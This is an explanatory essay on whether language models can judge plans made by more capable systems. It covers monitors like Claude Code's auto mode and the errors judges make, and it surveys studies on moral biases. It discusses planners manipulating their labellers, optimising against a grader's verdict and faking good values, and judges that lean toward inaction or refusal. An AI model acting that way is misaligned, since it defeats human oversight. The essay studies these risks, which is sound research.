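# Can language models judge plans made by more capable systems?

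## What does a language model do when it judges a plan?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions and write code. These systems can also rate an essay, a program, or another model's answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its common formats. The model can give one answer an absolute score, pick the better of two answers, or score an answer against a supplied reference answer.

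A language model may also rate a plan, meaning a proposed course of action toward some goal. The *planner* is the system, person or model that produces the plan, and the *judge* is the language model that rates, approves or rejects it. People use such judges largely because they cost less than human evaluation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes that human evaluation of open-ended text gives good judgements but is expensive and hard to scale. Whether a judge stays reliable when the planner is more capable than the judge, or more capable than any person, is a harder question. The answer depends on what people use the rating for and on what has to go right for the rating to be correct.

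### What people do with the rating

The least demanding use of a judge is choosing between plans. The planner writes several, the judge rates them, and the highest-rated one is used. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built an agent (a language model that can use software tools as well as write text) with a "search" mode that works this way. It drafts several plans and runs each one separately, and then a judge uses a list of criteria to pick the most promising run. Judging is easier here because the judge can see what happened. Most plans that matter can't be tried out first. Choosing is also easier because a judge that overrates every plan by the same amount will still pick the right one.

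Blocking is less forgiving, because a plan goes ahead only if its rating clears an absolute threshold. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's machine and traditionally asked permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model-based check takes over those approvals by default in new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts. When 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command, 13.6% of them stopped it, compared with 89% for the automatic check. These are the company's own figures, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so they are only weak evidence about subtle plans. Users also seem to read plans more carefully than commands, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for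 approval.

*OSGuard* (2026) describes a similar guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes something else. A judge that blocks actions can therefore also end up choosing among successive proposals from a planner that has received its objections.

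The third use is rewarding the planner during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a numerical reward for each one. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for instance, a model writes research reports and a judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on every item in a list of criteria. The weighted average of those scores is half of the reward, and the other half depends on format, citations and tool use.

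Developers mostly use a language model as a judge when nothing better is available. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) describes using judges for open-ended qualities that no program can verify, and automatic checks for tasks with a definite result. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly. Anthropic uses Claude to produce "rankings of possible responses" based on the document that sets out Claude's intended values, and can use those rankings to train later versions of Claude.

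Rewarding differs from the other two uses because it changes the planner. A judge that overrates confident prose will approve some bad plans if it only blocks plans, but if it also trains the planner, the planner will learn to write confident prose. *Selection pressure* is how strongly plans are searched, filtered or trained for a high rating, and it can make the top-rated plans worse than they look.

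Most of the judging that language models do today concerns small decisions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) lists typical ones, such as routing a support request, flagging a harmful message or checking a claim against a document. Whether to run a shell command is a bigger decision, and whether to adopt a public-health programme is far bigger, but the judgement has the same structure in each case, one simple enough to write down.

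### From the plan to the score

Carrying out a plan p produces an outcome o with a true value V(o), which is how good or bad the outcome is, all things considered. Where luck matters, V(o) is an average over the ways things could go, so that misfortune does not make a sensible plan count as a bad one. A judge that rates the plan in advance has no access to o. It reads a description d and returns a score J(d).

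*HazardArena* (2026), for example, includes a judge for a planner that controls a robot arm. The description d consists of the robot's instruction, a single camera image and a short phrase for the type of action, such as "pour" or "insert", sometimes with the names of the objects involved. The judge returns a risk score between 0 and 1, the word ALLOW or REFUSE, and a brief reason. A hazard outside the camera's view is missing from d unless the text mentions it.

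For the score to be right, J(d) has to match V(o). Two in-between quantities help to locate the ways in which it can fail to. Let o_d be the outcome that a perfect forecaster would expect after reading d and learning nothing else about this particular plan. Let o_J be the outcome that the judge in effect expects. If scores and values share a scale, then

J(d) − V(o) = [V(o_d) − V(o)] + [V(o_J) − V(o_d)] + [J(d) − V(o_J)]

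The added terms cancel, so the equation holds for any plan and any judge. The first bracket is the description error, where d omits or misstates something that even a perfect reader could not recover. The second is the foresight error, where the judge mispredicts what follows from the plan as described. The third is the valuation error, where the judge misjudges how good or bad an outcome is. The equation does not describe how the model works internally. A judge may produce its score in one step, without anything inside it that could properly be called a forecast.

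Suppose a planner proposes to end a wheat disease by releasing an engineered fungus that destroys the organism responsible. The plan's description accurately gives the expected yield, the cost and the results of field trials. It leaves out that the fungus will spread to wild plants, where it will wipe out several species of grass and much of what lives on them. On an invented scale where leaving things as they are scores 0, the true value V(o) is −70.

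Suppose the planner left out a greenhouse result showing that the fungus infects wild grasses. A perfect forecaster that read only d would not know about this result, but it would still worry because fungal spores travel, and it might notice that the trials covered nothing outside the field. It would put the plan at −20, which makes the description error 50 points. The judge considers only the wheat and in effect expects an outcome worth +50, which adds a foresight error of 70. It then slightly overvalues the extra grain and returns +60, a valuation error of 10. The score is 130 points too high, and only 10 of those points come from the judge's values.

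If the description also said that the fungus will spread to wild grasses and eliminate several species, the judge would no longer have to work out that consequence for itself. If it still returned +60 because it gives wild species no weight, the fault would be almost entirely in its values. *Valuation* is deciding how good or bad a given consequence is, and *foresight* is predicting what a plan would cause beyond what its description says.

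*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. In the paper, a decision needs only "evaluation" if the right option can be judged from the information in the input, and it depends on "simulation" if finding that option requires a prediction that the input does not contain. (This "evaluation" is a bit broader than valuation, since it includes checking a listed answer against the facts of a question.) Yang and colleagues point out that the difference lies in how the decision is presented, not in which model makes it. The judge they tested did far better on decisions that needed only evaluation. So a high score on a test in which every consequence is written out does not show that a model can judge the fungus example as first described.

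A plan can misdescribe what an agent will do even when the planner is honest. Oota and colleagues had agents declare a plan and then handed that plan to a general-purpose execution loop. In three of their four test environments, 12% to 45% of runs carried out the declared steps in the declared order, depending on the model and the environment. In the fourth, 42% to 68% did. A judge that approved the declared plan would often have approved a sequence of steps that the run did not follow.

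A longer description of a plan does not always help a model judge it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools return. Anthropic's engineers removed that text because they feared the agent's arguments would lead the check to a bad decision. When they put it back, the check did worse on their test of overstepping agents. Without the text, though, the check sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a specific job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

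Any of the three errors can lead to a *false approval*, which is approval of a plan that is harmful or does not work. These are separate failings. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) scores robot plans once for reaching the goal and again for reaching it without triggering a danger, and a plan can pass the first test and fail the second. The Claude Code check falsely approved about one in six of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), judges commonly wrongly approve and wrongly reject at rates that matter, yet most systems built on them treat their verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb.

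A judge's errors can also cancel out and produce a correct verdict. A judge with a general bias against engineered organisms might correctly reject the fungus without considering wild grasses. That verdict would be poor evidence that the judge will be right about the next plan.

### Two senses of "beyond human capability"

When people worry about judging plans beyond human capability, they may mean that the planner is better at the task than the judge, or than anyone. The difference in ability between planner and judge is the *capability gap*. People may also mean that nobody can supply the right answer to test the judge against. These two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

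Mathematics can have a capability gap without a missing answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model writes candidate solutions, filters them by checking its own work, and passes the remaining ones as guidance to an agent that writes a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A solution counts only if a strict verifier accepts the proof, no matter how much more capable the model is than its readers. A town's thirty-year housing plan may come from an ordinary official, yet nobody can say today whether it will work. The fungus plan would have both problems if it came from a system that knew more biology than any biologist.

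Reliability is hard to measure when the right answer is unknown. The obvious method is to collect many plans, compare J(d) with V(o) for each, and count the false approvals, but this requires a source for V(o). Existing tests all have one. *CAPSafe* (2026) asks models to label actions in described surroundings as safe or unsafe. Because the right labels are known, it can report that GPT-5-mini was correct 90.7% of the time, recognising 97.4% of the unsafe actions and 84% of the safe ones. The robot-planning study above specifies the effects of every action in a formal language, so a program can compute whether a plan ends in danger.

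In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of agent runs, one better and one worse, to test judges. To check the labels, they had two annotators independently choose the preferable run in a sample of pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.86 for cases about refusing unsafe requests and 0.71 for complex planning, the lowest of the four categories. The samples were small (51 and 80 pairs), and 0.71 is still respectable, but the annotators were able to follow these tasks.

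Without people who know the answer, the other ways to check a judge are all weaker. One is to wait and see what the plan does, but for the fungus that means finding out after the release. Waiting also yields outcomes only for approved plans, so it misses good plans that the judge wrongly rejected. Another is to check whether several judges agree, but if they have all learned from similar text, they may all focus on wheat. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends giving the judge a reference answer when it may lack reliable knowledge, but here there is none to give. Even where experts exist, their time is scarce. The *Thomson* developers calibrate their judges against specialists' preferences but cannot repeat the expert review after every change to a judge, so they screen new versions with a cheaper measure of how reliably the judge tells answers apart.

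The remaining option is to test the judge on plans that people can grade and assume that the result carries over to plans they cannot. That assumption needs justification. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. If so, a judge's record on plans it could have written may overstate how well it judges plans it could not have written.

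## Does knowing human values make a language model a usable judge of plans?

A judge can score a plan wrongly because it mispredicts the outcome or because it misjudges how good that outcome is. Early writers on the dangers of advanced AI focused on the second error. They worried that people care about too many things for anyone to write them all down for a machine. Language models now answer everyday moral questions sensibly without such a list, and in 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's minds about how hard the problem is. If he was right, evaluating outcomes may be the part of judging plans that needs the least further work.

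Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this worry in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the wish comes true when she flies out of it. The wish didn't specify that she should survive, and a wish for her survival would still allow her to be horribly burned. Yudkowsky granted that a finite description could capture all the judgements a person would make about outcomes, but he thought it would be long. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the example of Mickey Mouse, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. MIRI's writers called the task of picking out valuable outcomes for an advanced AI "value identification".

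### Barnett's argument

Barnett starts from a claim about what MIRI's researchers believed. They expected it to be hard, he argues, to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. (He does not say they expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, though several of them answered as if he had.)

Barnett's next premise is that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones described in text almost as well as an average person. It also did so legibly, meaning that people could ask it and get an answer. Barnett emphasizes legibility because a machine might understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding to score anything.

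He concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement. He later added that, whether or not human values are simple, the important point was that developers now had a representation of them that was easy to obtain and use, and could provide feedback while they trained other systems.

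The evidence for the middle premise was mostly people's experience of talking to GPT-4, not a systematic test of its moral judgement. Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that near-future models would match people in moral judgement. One commenter doubted it and compared the problem to self-driving cars, arguing that it is much easier to build a system that is usually right than one that reliably avoids mistakes. The difference matters most for a judge that blocks dangerous actions, because even a single mistake may be unacceptable.

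Developers have since done much of what Barnett described, and they now use models' verdicts to reward other models. This shows that the method is useful, but not that the verdicts would be adequate for plans that no person could have written.

Barnett claimed less than some of his readers supposed. He said that a good value function would not make an AI care about what the function scores highly. He also thought that superintelligence would need better methods of oversight, partly because strange errors might appear when a system pushes a human-level specification of values to extremes. He still saw catastrophic bugs and gradual value drift as risks. For broadly human-level AI, he gave his general strategy an above 50% chance of working to his own satisfaction.

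### Predicting approval and wanting the right thing

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a goal into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes makes that goal bigger and easier to get wrong. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect the machine soon.

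Another participant explained why a system might predict people well without having good goals. A system with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions, and training will tend to correct those beliefs. But a system with bad goals can predict as well as any other, so its goals don't get corrected in the same way. The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalises, and that if half of the training examples reward acting well, training will penalise bad conduct as much as false beliefs.

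This exchange matters more for planners than for judges. A judge has to report how good outcomes are, and a system can do that without wanting or pursuing good ones, much as an insurer can put a price on fire damage without caring whether the house burns.

Part of Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the report itself, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out that GPT-4 had learned from human feedback to give answers that people rate well. A commenter called Writer concluded that a value function built from those answers is still a stand-in for human values. For most outcomes an ordinary person could describe, what people approve of and what is good will largely coincide. They are most likely to differ when an outcome looks fine to the people who gave the feedback but isn't, and a plan from a more capable system could easily lead to such an outcome.

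The legibility premise has a related weakness, because it requires the judge to answer honestly. A commenter called dsj thought GPT-4 was not clever enough to pretend to have good values while waiting for a chance to act on bad ones. That seems a fair assessment, but it is reassuring only because GPT-4 is limited. The obvious way to narrow a capability gap is to use a stronger judge, which might be able to keep up the pretence.

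### Is asking a model better than phoning a person?

One commenter summed up Barnett's position by saying that human values may be complicated, but a short program can now call GPT and ask what is good. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is an equally short instruction but solves very little of the alignment problem, and that phoning a moral philosopher would not solve much more. Many people can already tell good outcomes from bad, so a model that only matches them has to help in some other way.

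One advantage of a language model that knows human values is the number of judgements it can supply. One writer argued that a person can give only so much moral advice, whereas a model could supply enough judgements to train another system for far longer and at far greater speed. But more judgements don't help with a plan that the model would misjudge in the same way a person would.

Other commenters objected to the analogy. They said a phone call fails because the person who answers lacks the context of the decision, could not take it all in, and is slower and less intelligent than the system that is calling. They argued that a language model built into the planner would have none of these limitations. One compared it to consulting somebody as intelligent as you who is plugged directly into your brain and can follow your train of thought.

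That is a good answer to the telephone analogy, but it assumes there is no capability gap, because a judge that shares everything the planner knows is by definition not a weaker judge. Most current judges are more like the person on the phone, since they read a description that somebody else has prepared. The check that guards Claude Code, for instance, never sees the agent's own prose.

A judge that shares the planner's train of thought also shares its mistakes. In the wheat fungus example, if the planner never thought about wild grasses, the judge probably will not either. If the planner did think about them and was indifferent, sharing its train of thought could help a great deal, provided the judge can read the relevant thoughts. Barnett's argument does not depend on a judge of this kind, and GPT-4's good answers are not evidence that anyone can build one.

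### How far ordinary judgement reaches

A commenter called Max H doubted that people could learn much from GPT-4 about systems above human level. He found it surprising that a system clearly below human level could be so fluent and know so much, but he thought this was enough to explain its moral competence. A system with superhuman fluency and recall, and somewhat below-average deduction and reasoning about consequences, would in his view be able to tell moral from immoral actions about as well as an average person. MIRI's researchers had always placed the hard problems at human level and above, so he thought they were right to change their minds only slightly.

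His explanation is a particular problem for judging plans. If a model can recognise a bad outcome mainly because it has read many descriptions of bad outcomes, it can evaluate outcomes well and still be poor at predicting which ones a plan will lead to. GPT-4's successors reason much better than it did, so the description is dated, but a model can still be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

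The commenter gallabytes gave a reason to take evidence from weaker systems more seriously, which is that deep learning researchers can usually test a technique on small models, and then on gradually larger ones, to see whether it keeps working. For judges, this suggests widening the capability gap between judge and planner a little at a time and tracking the rate of false approvals. This approach is sensible as long as someone can still tell which approvals were false.

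One commenter also noticed that people in the discussion disagreed about what "human values" means. Barnett meant what people say they value when asked, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would value after much more knowledge and reflection, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". You can learn what people say they value by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. Finding out what they would value on reflection requires somebody to do the reflecting, which the commenter thought was about as hard as original science and well beyond GPT-4.

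Soares proposed a test: train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with something like extrapolated volition on its own. He expected the next generation of models to fail, and he admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability in question.

Barnett replied that limited tasks need much less than a full theory of value. Yudkowsky had himself argued that it should be easier to tell an AI what counts as an acceptable way to cure cancer, one that doesn't kill patients or cause other harm, than to give it a complete account of what is good. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, also doubted that the dispute depended on superhuman moral wisdom. He would have been satisfied with an AI that built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down, which would not require it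 to solve any hard ethical problems.

Barnett's argument seems to hold for most plans. Nobody needs extrapolated volition to see that wiping out several species of grass counts heavily against a wheat treatment. Ordinary judgement gives less guidance when a plan would put someone in a position no one has ever held. The commenter Vaniver observed that being a good neighbour does not make someone a good judge or a good general, and that people have done very little serious thinking about how to govern with godlike power. Judging a plan that hands an AI system control over a country's institutions would require that kind of thinking, and a model that has learned what people usually say may have little of it to draw on.

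### Asking about a plan and searching for a yes

Another participant asked whether Barnett was proposing to prompt a model with "how good is this outcome?" and then build an agent that maximised the answer. Barnett was reluctant to commit to an exact design. He mostly described a judge that helps to train the planner, but his value function could also be used in a much more modest way, and the two uses place very different demands on the judge.

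In the modest version, as one commenter described it, a planner produces a plan, which goes ahead only if a person or a language model reads and approves it. The planner does not search for the plan whose description will get the strongest approval. The commenter noted that this resembles Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "tool AI", software that works out what to do and shows the result to its user instead of acting on it.

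Suppose that one in every 10,000 plans, at random, is a harmful plan that a judge scores far too highly. If the judge evaluates a single plan that wasn't selected for its score, the chance of such an error is 0.01%. If a system searches 100,000 plans for the highest score, it can expect to find about ten of these errors, and one of them will probably win. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the search puts much more selection pressure on it.

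Image models came up in the same discussion as a parallel. A model that generates faces can learn what typical faces look like and produce more of them. Older systems such as DeepDream instead altered an image to make a network respond to it as strongly as possible. One commenter said that a model can represent typical cases well without being robust against optimisation, and that robustness is far harder to achieve. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to the sort of questions people ask, but a maximiser would give it outcomes to judge that nobody had thought to ask about.

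Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pressed Barnett on what the planner would aim for. Barnett thought it should pursue outcomes that the judge would rate highly when working normally, so that it would gain nothing by tampering with the judge. Kokotajlo then imagined a planner that reads a paper containing harmful text that the judge happens to score highly. A planner with Barnett's objective would then produce that text, because the judge is working normally when it makes the mistake. Alex Turner has argued more broadly against designing agents to optimise for a grader's verdict.

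Zack Davis presented much of this disagreement as a dialogue between Simplicia, who is encouraged by the success of language models, and Doomimir, who is pessimistic. Simplicia points out that GPT-4 can reason about means and ends and still obeys when told to stop. Doomimir answers that people cannot train a superintelligence by labelling good plans, because a powerful enough planner will work out how to manipulate the labellers. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs systems that powerful, when many cheap, very intelligent and obedient ones might be enough.

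A reader of the dialogue replied that it matters whether people label plans or outcomes. If they label plans, they have to work out the consequences themselves, so a planner that has learned to win their approval may propose plans that don't work. This limits what the planner can achieve, which is some protection against a planner with bad goals. If they label outcomes instead, the planner gets accurate feedback about what works, which brings back the older worries about a capable system with a slightly wrong goal. On this view, a weak judge of plans fails partly by approving plans that don't work. That gives little protection if the plan is to release a fungus, because the release can fail to cure the wheat and still destroy the grasses.

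Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model (2023) relies on assessing plans after they are made. Drexler observes that the same agent doesn't have to hold the goals, make the plans and carry them out. Some models can propose plans while others assess them, people can choose among the proposals using those assessments, and other systems can then carry out limited tasks. A proposer with no concern for human welfare might still produce a plan worth adopting, so the design doesn't depend on putting all of human value into one powerful agent. This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett.

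The separation is only useful if the proposers are not optimizing for the assessors' approval. Even if every component kept its own job, developers could undermine the separation without noticing, by training the proposers on the assessors' scores or by letting a proposer revise a rejected plan until an assessor approves it.

Even without any such pressure, someone has to put the plan into words, which the commenter who described the wait-for-approval arrangement raised as an unsolved problem with it. Two different plans can fit the same description, and whoever writes the description chooses what to mention based on their own values and assumptions. Suppose one version of the fungus dies outside wheat fields and has a true value of +50, while another spreads to wild grasses and has a value of −70. If both are described the same way, the judge has to give them the same score, however good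 its values are, and at least one of the scores must be wrong by 60 points or more.

### An outcome that somebody has already described

The original statement of the value identification problem relied on the AI to handle this difficulty. In one version, which Barnett quotes and takes to be Yudkowsky's, the task is to find a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns its value. The passage adds that such a function would probably solve the whole problem, because a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the world. The AI would make the forecast, and the function would only have to evaluate it.

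Someone who asks a language model to judge a plan can't give it such a complete description. When Soares tried to restate Barnett's case, he imagined asking a model what to do if Alice is in labour and the car meant to take her to hospital has a flat tyre. That question includes everything that makes the situation urgent. A model could answer thousands of such questions correctly, agree that driving wild grasses to extinction would be terrible, and still approve the fungus because it did not consider that the spores would leave the field. Barnett and his critics could settle all their disagreements about human values and still not know how often a model would miss a consequence like this.

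## How well do language models judge consequences that are stated?

In 2023, people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps on its own. Some of them worried that if a user asked it to end cancer, it might decide to kill everyone. As a simple test, a participant in one online discussion proposed telling the model that Tom asks an AI assistant to end cancer and the assistant kills all life on Earth so that no cancer can occur, then asking the model whether the assistant satisfied Tom's request.

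The participant tried this four times on an older GPT model and counted two of the answers as technically a yes. Another person then asked GPT-4 the question four times. In every answer, GPT-4 acknowledged in some form that the assistant had prevented cancer, but condemned what it had done. When the second person asked it to reduce each answer to a yes or a no, it gave four noes. The first participant very tentatively called this good news, and added that it would be concerning if other versions of the question gave different results.

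The result was good news about valuation only, because GPT-4 was told that the assistant kills all life on Earth and did not have to predict it. The catastrophe was a *stated consequence*, an effect of the plan that appears in what the judge reads. Suppose GPT-4 had been told only that the assistant would release a compound that permanently stops all cells from dividing. That would end cancer too, but the death of nearly everything would be an *unstated consequence*, one that the judge has to work out for itself. GPT-4 might well have passed that version, which would have tested prediction as well as valuation.

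Four answers to one question, graded by the model that gave them, are weak evidence anyway. Larger studies also tend to state the important facts, so they mostly test what Yang and colleagues call evaluation and leave out simulation. If Barnett was right about how well models know ordinary human values, models should do well on these studies.

### Comparisons with people

For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which was which. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher than the people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

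That headline overstates the study's findings. Participants rated how good the reasoning seemed, and the study compared GPT-4 with university undergraduates. A peer-reviewed reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the style of the language. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that people do not always recognise good advice. A judge of plans usually returns a score or a verdict, so writing well does not help it.

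Comparing the verdicts themselves is more informative. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, models decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the paper compares their preferences with the public's. It measures how strongly each of nine factors, such as a person's age or whether they are obeying the law, affects the choice. A model could share the public's preference for sparing people who obey the law but hold it more or less strongly.

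Weights matter because most plans have both good and bad effects. In the wheat fungus example, the extra grain was worth +50 and the whole plan −70, so the loss of the wild grasses counted for −120. A judge that counts this loss as bad, but gives it only 40% of its proper weight, will score the plan at 50 − 48 = +2. It will then rank releasing the fungus above doing nothing, even though it was told every consequence and got the sign of each one right.

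The identity of the people affected can also shift a model's choices. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving protected attributes such as race and sex. They found significant biases in all nine models they tested, and the preferred groups varied with the model and the dilemma. A model may therefore score two otherwise identical plans differently if they state that different people will be harmed.

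Results like these call for some caution. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A model may also reach a correct verdict through poor reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) is one attempt to evaluate the reasoning as well as the outcome.

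### Inaction and the word "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested four models for this bias: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Unlike people, they also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their recommendation.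 The models showed both biases again in reworded dilemmas, which the researchers also gave to 474 new participants, and in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit.

The last experiment looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that tuning did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier concluded that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of a model's answers to detect or prevent such biases. The experiment covered only one family of models, but it supports the worry that a model trained to give answers people like will value outcomes a little differently from those people.

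*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has since measured omission bias on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model says whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless somebody intervenes, and the model says whether to stop him. Someone who favours killing the deer should answer yes and then no, and someone who opposes it should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets the friend kill it in the second, so it favours inaction rather than either outcome.

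Among the eight models, the share of scenarios with two noes ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, for instance, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered yes to both versions 23% of the time, and two yeses are as inconsistent as two noes. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, though the share of scenarios with two yeses sometimes rose as the bias fell.

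Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which five simulated followers of different ethical theories had disagreed. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all valid scenarios. All eight models were small or fairly old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, so the results don't show whether the best current models share the bias.

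The effect of omission bias on a judge's decisions depends on what happens if the judge does nothing. When a plan needs permission to start, a judge that leans toward inaction will reject too many good plans. When a plan is already running and the judge has to step in to stop it, the same judge will wrongly let bad plans continue. Developers who see a judge hesitate to approve plans might mistake this bias for caution, and only later find that the judge is equally reluctant to stop a plan.

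Some of the reluctance may be worth keeping. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human cognitive biases often serve people well, and that removing one from a model involves an ethical choice about which biases it should have. If wrongly approving a plan does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, a judge should lean toward rejection. But it should do so in both situations above, and omission bias favors approval in the second.

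Newer models still show the other bias, toward one answer word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials in which ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged 20 dilemmas with different amounts of reasoning allowed. A model that says yes when asked whether it approves of something should say no when asked whether it opposes it. In all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the form of the question measurably affected the answer.

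Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both a question and its reverse. Huang also varied the order of the options, and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position as the second option. GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, scored −0.08 on the same test without reasoning, so it would have passed an ordinary check with reversed questions. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna leaned toward the option that affirmed the question, scoring +0.42. A judge with this bias that reports its verdict as a letter would tend to call a plan safe when asked whether it is safe, and dangerous when asked whether it is dangerous.

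More reasoning changed these biases but did not reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 was nearly free of them at maximum reasoning, but several other new models were not. The number of trials makes the study look more precise than it is, because each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas and others might give different figures.

The effect of wording is fairly easy to reduce. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, without listed options, and had a second model record which course of action each had chosen. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the cases that both scored. The recorded decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87), and those ratings varied much less with wording than the yes/no answers did. A developer who wants a usable verdict on a plan should probably ask for a written decision or a graded score and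 convert it afterwards. This makes the judge more consistent, but it can still give wild grasses too little weight.

### Judging recorded behaviour

Dilemmas are short, and most are deliberately hard. Safety judges more often read a record of what another system wrote or did and decide whether it was acceptable. The moral question is usually easier than in a dilemma, but the text is much longer.

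Models do well when the text is short. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models on 534 items, most of them another model's answers. The judge had to classify each item, for example as encouraging physical harm or giving instructions for a crime. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. One person supplied all the labels, so the study measures agreement with that person. The researchers also had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the harmful text they were meant to judge.

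In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) offer a rare comparison of one model working with and without the important facts stated. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The requests only hint at these circumstances. Fifteen models gave advice, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored it from 1 to 5. When scoring for harm, Gemini could read a full description of the circumstances.

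As a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed well with annotators from the regions concerned (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was also one of the fifteen advisers, a role in which it had to infer the circumstances from the request, and its advice averaged only 2.85 out of 5 for safety. The comparison is rough because giving advice is a different task from judging it, and because the model scored its own advice. Still, the results fit the idea that a model can recognise harm when given a full account of the circumstances but miss the same harm when it has to infer them.

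Language models find records of agents at work harder to judge. On Wang and colleagues' pairs of agent runs, where guessing gives 50%, the best judge overall, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70%. On the pairs about refusing unsafe requests, GPT-5 scored 84.8%, but another general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B, scored 40.7%. There are only 51 of these safety pairs, so each one changes a score by about two percentage points.

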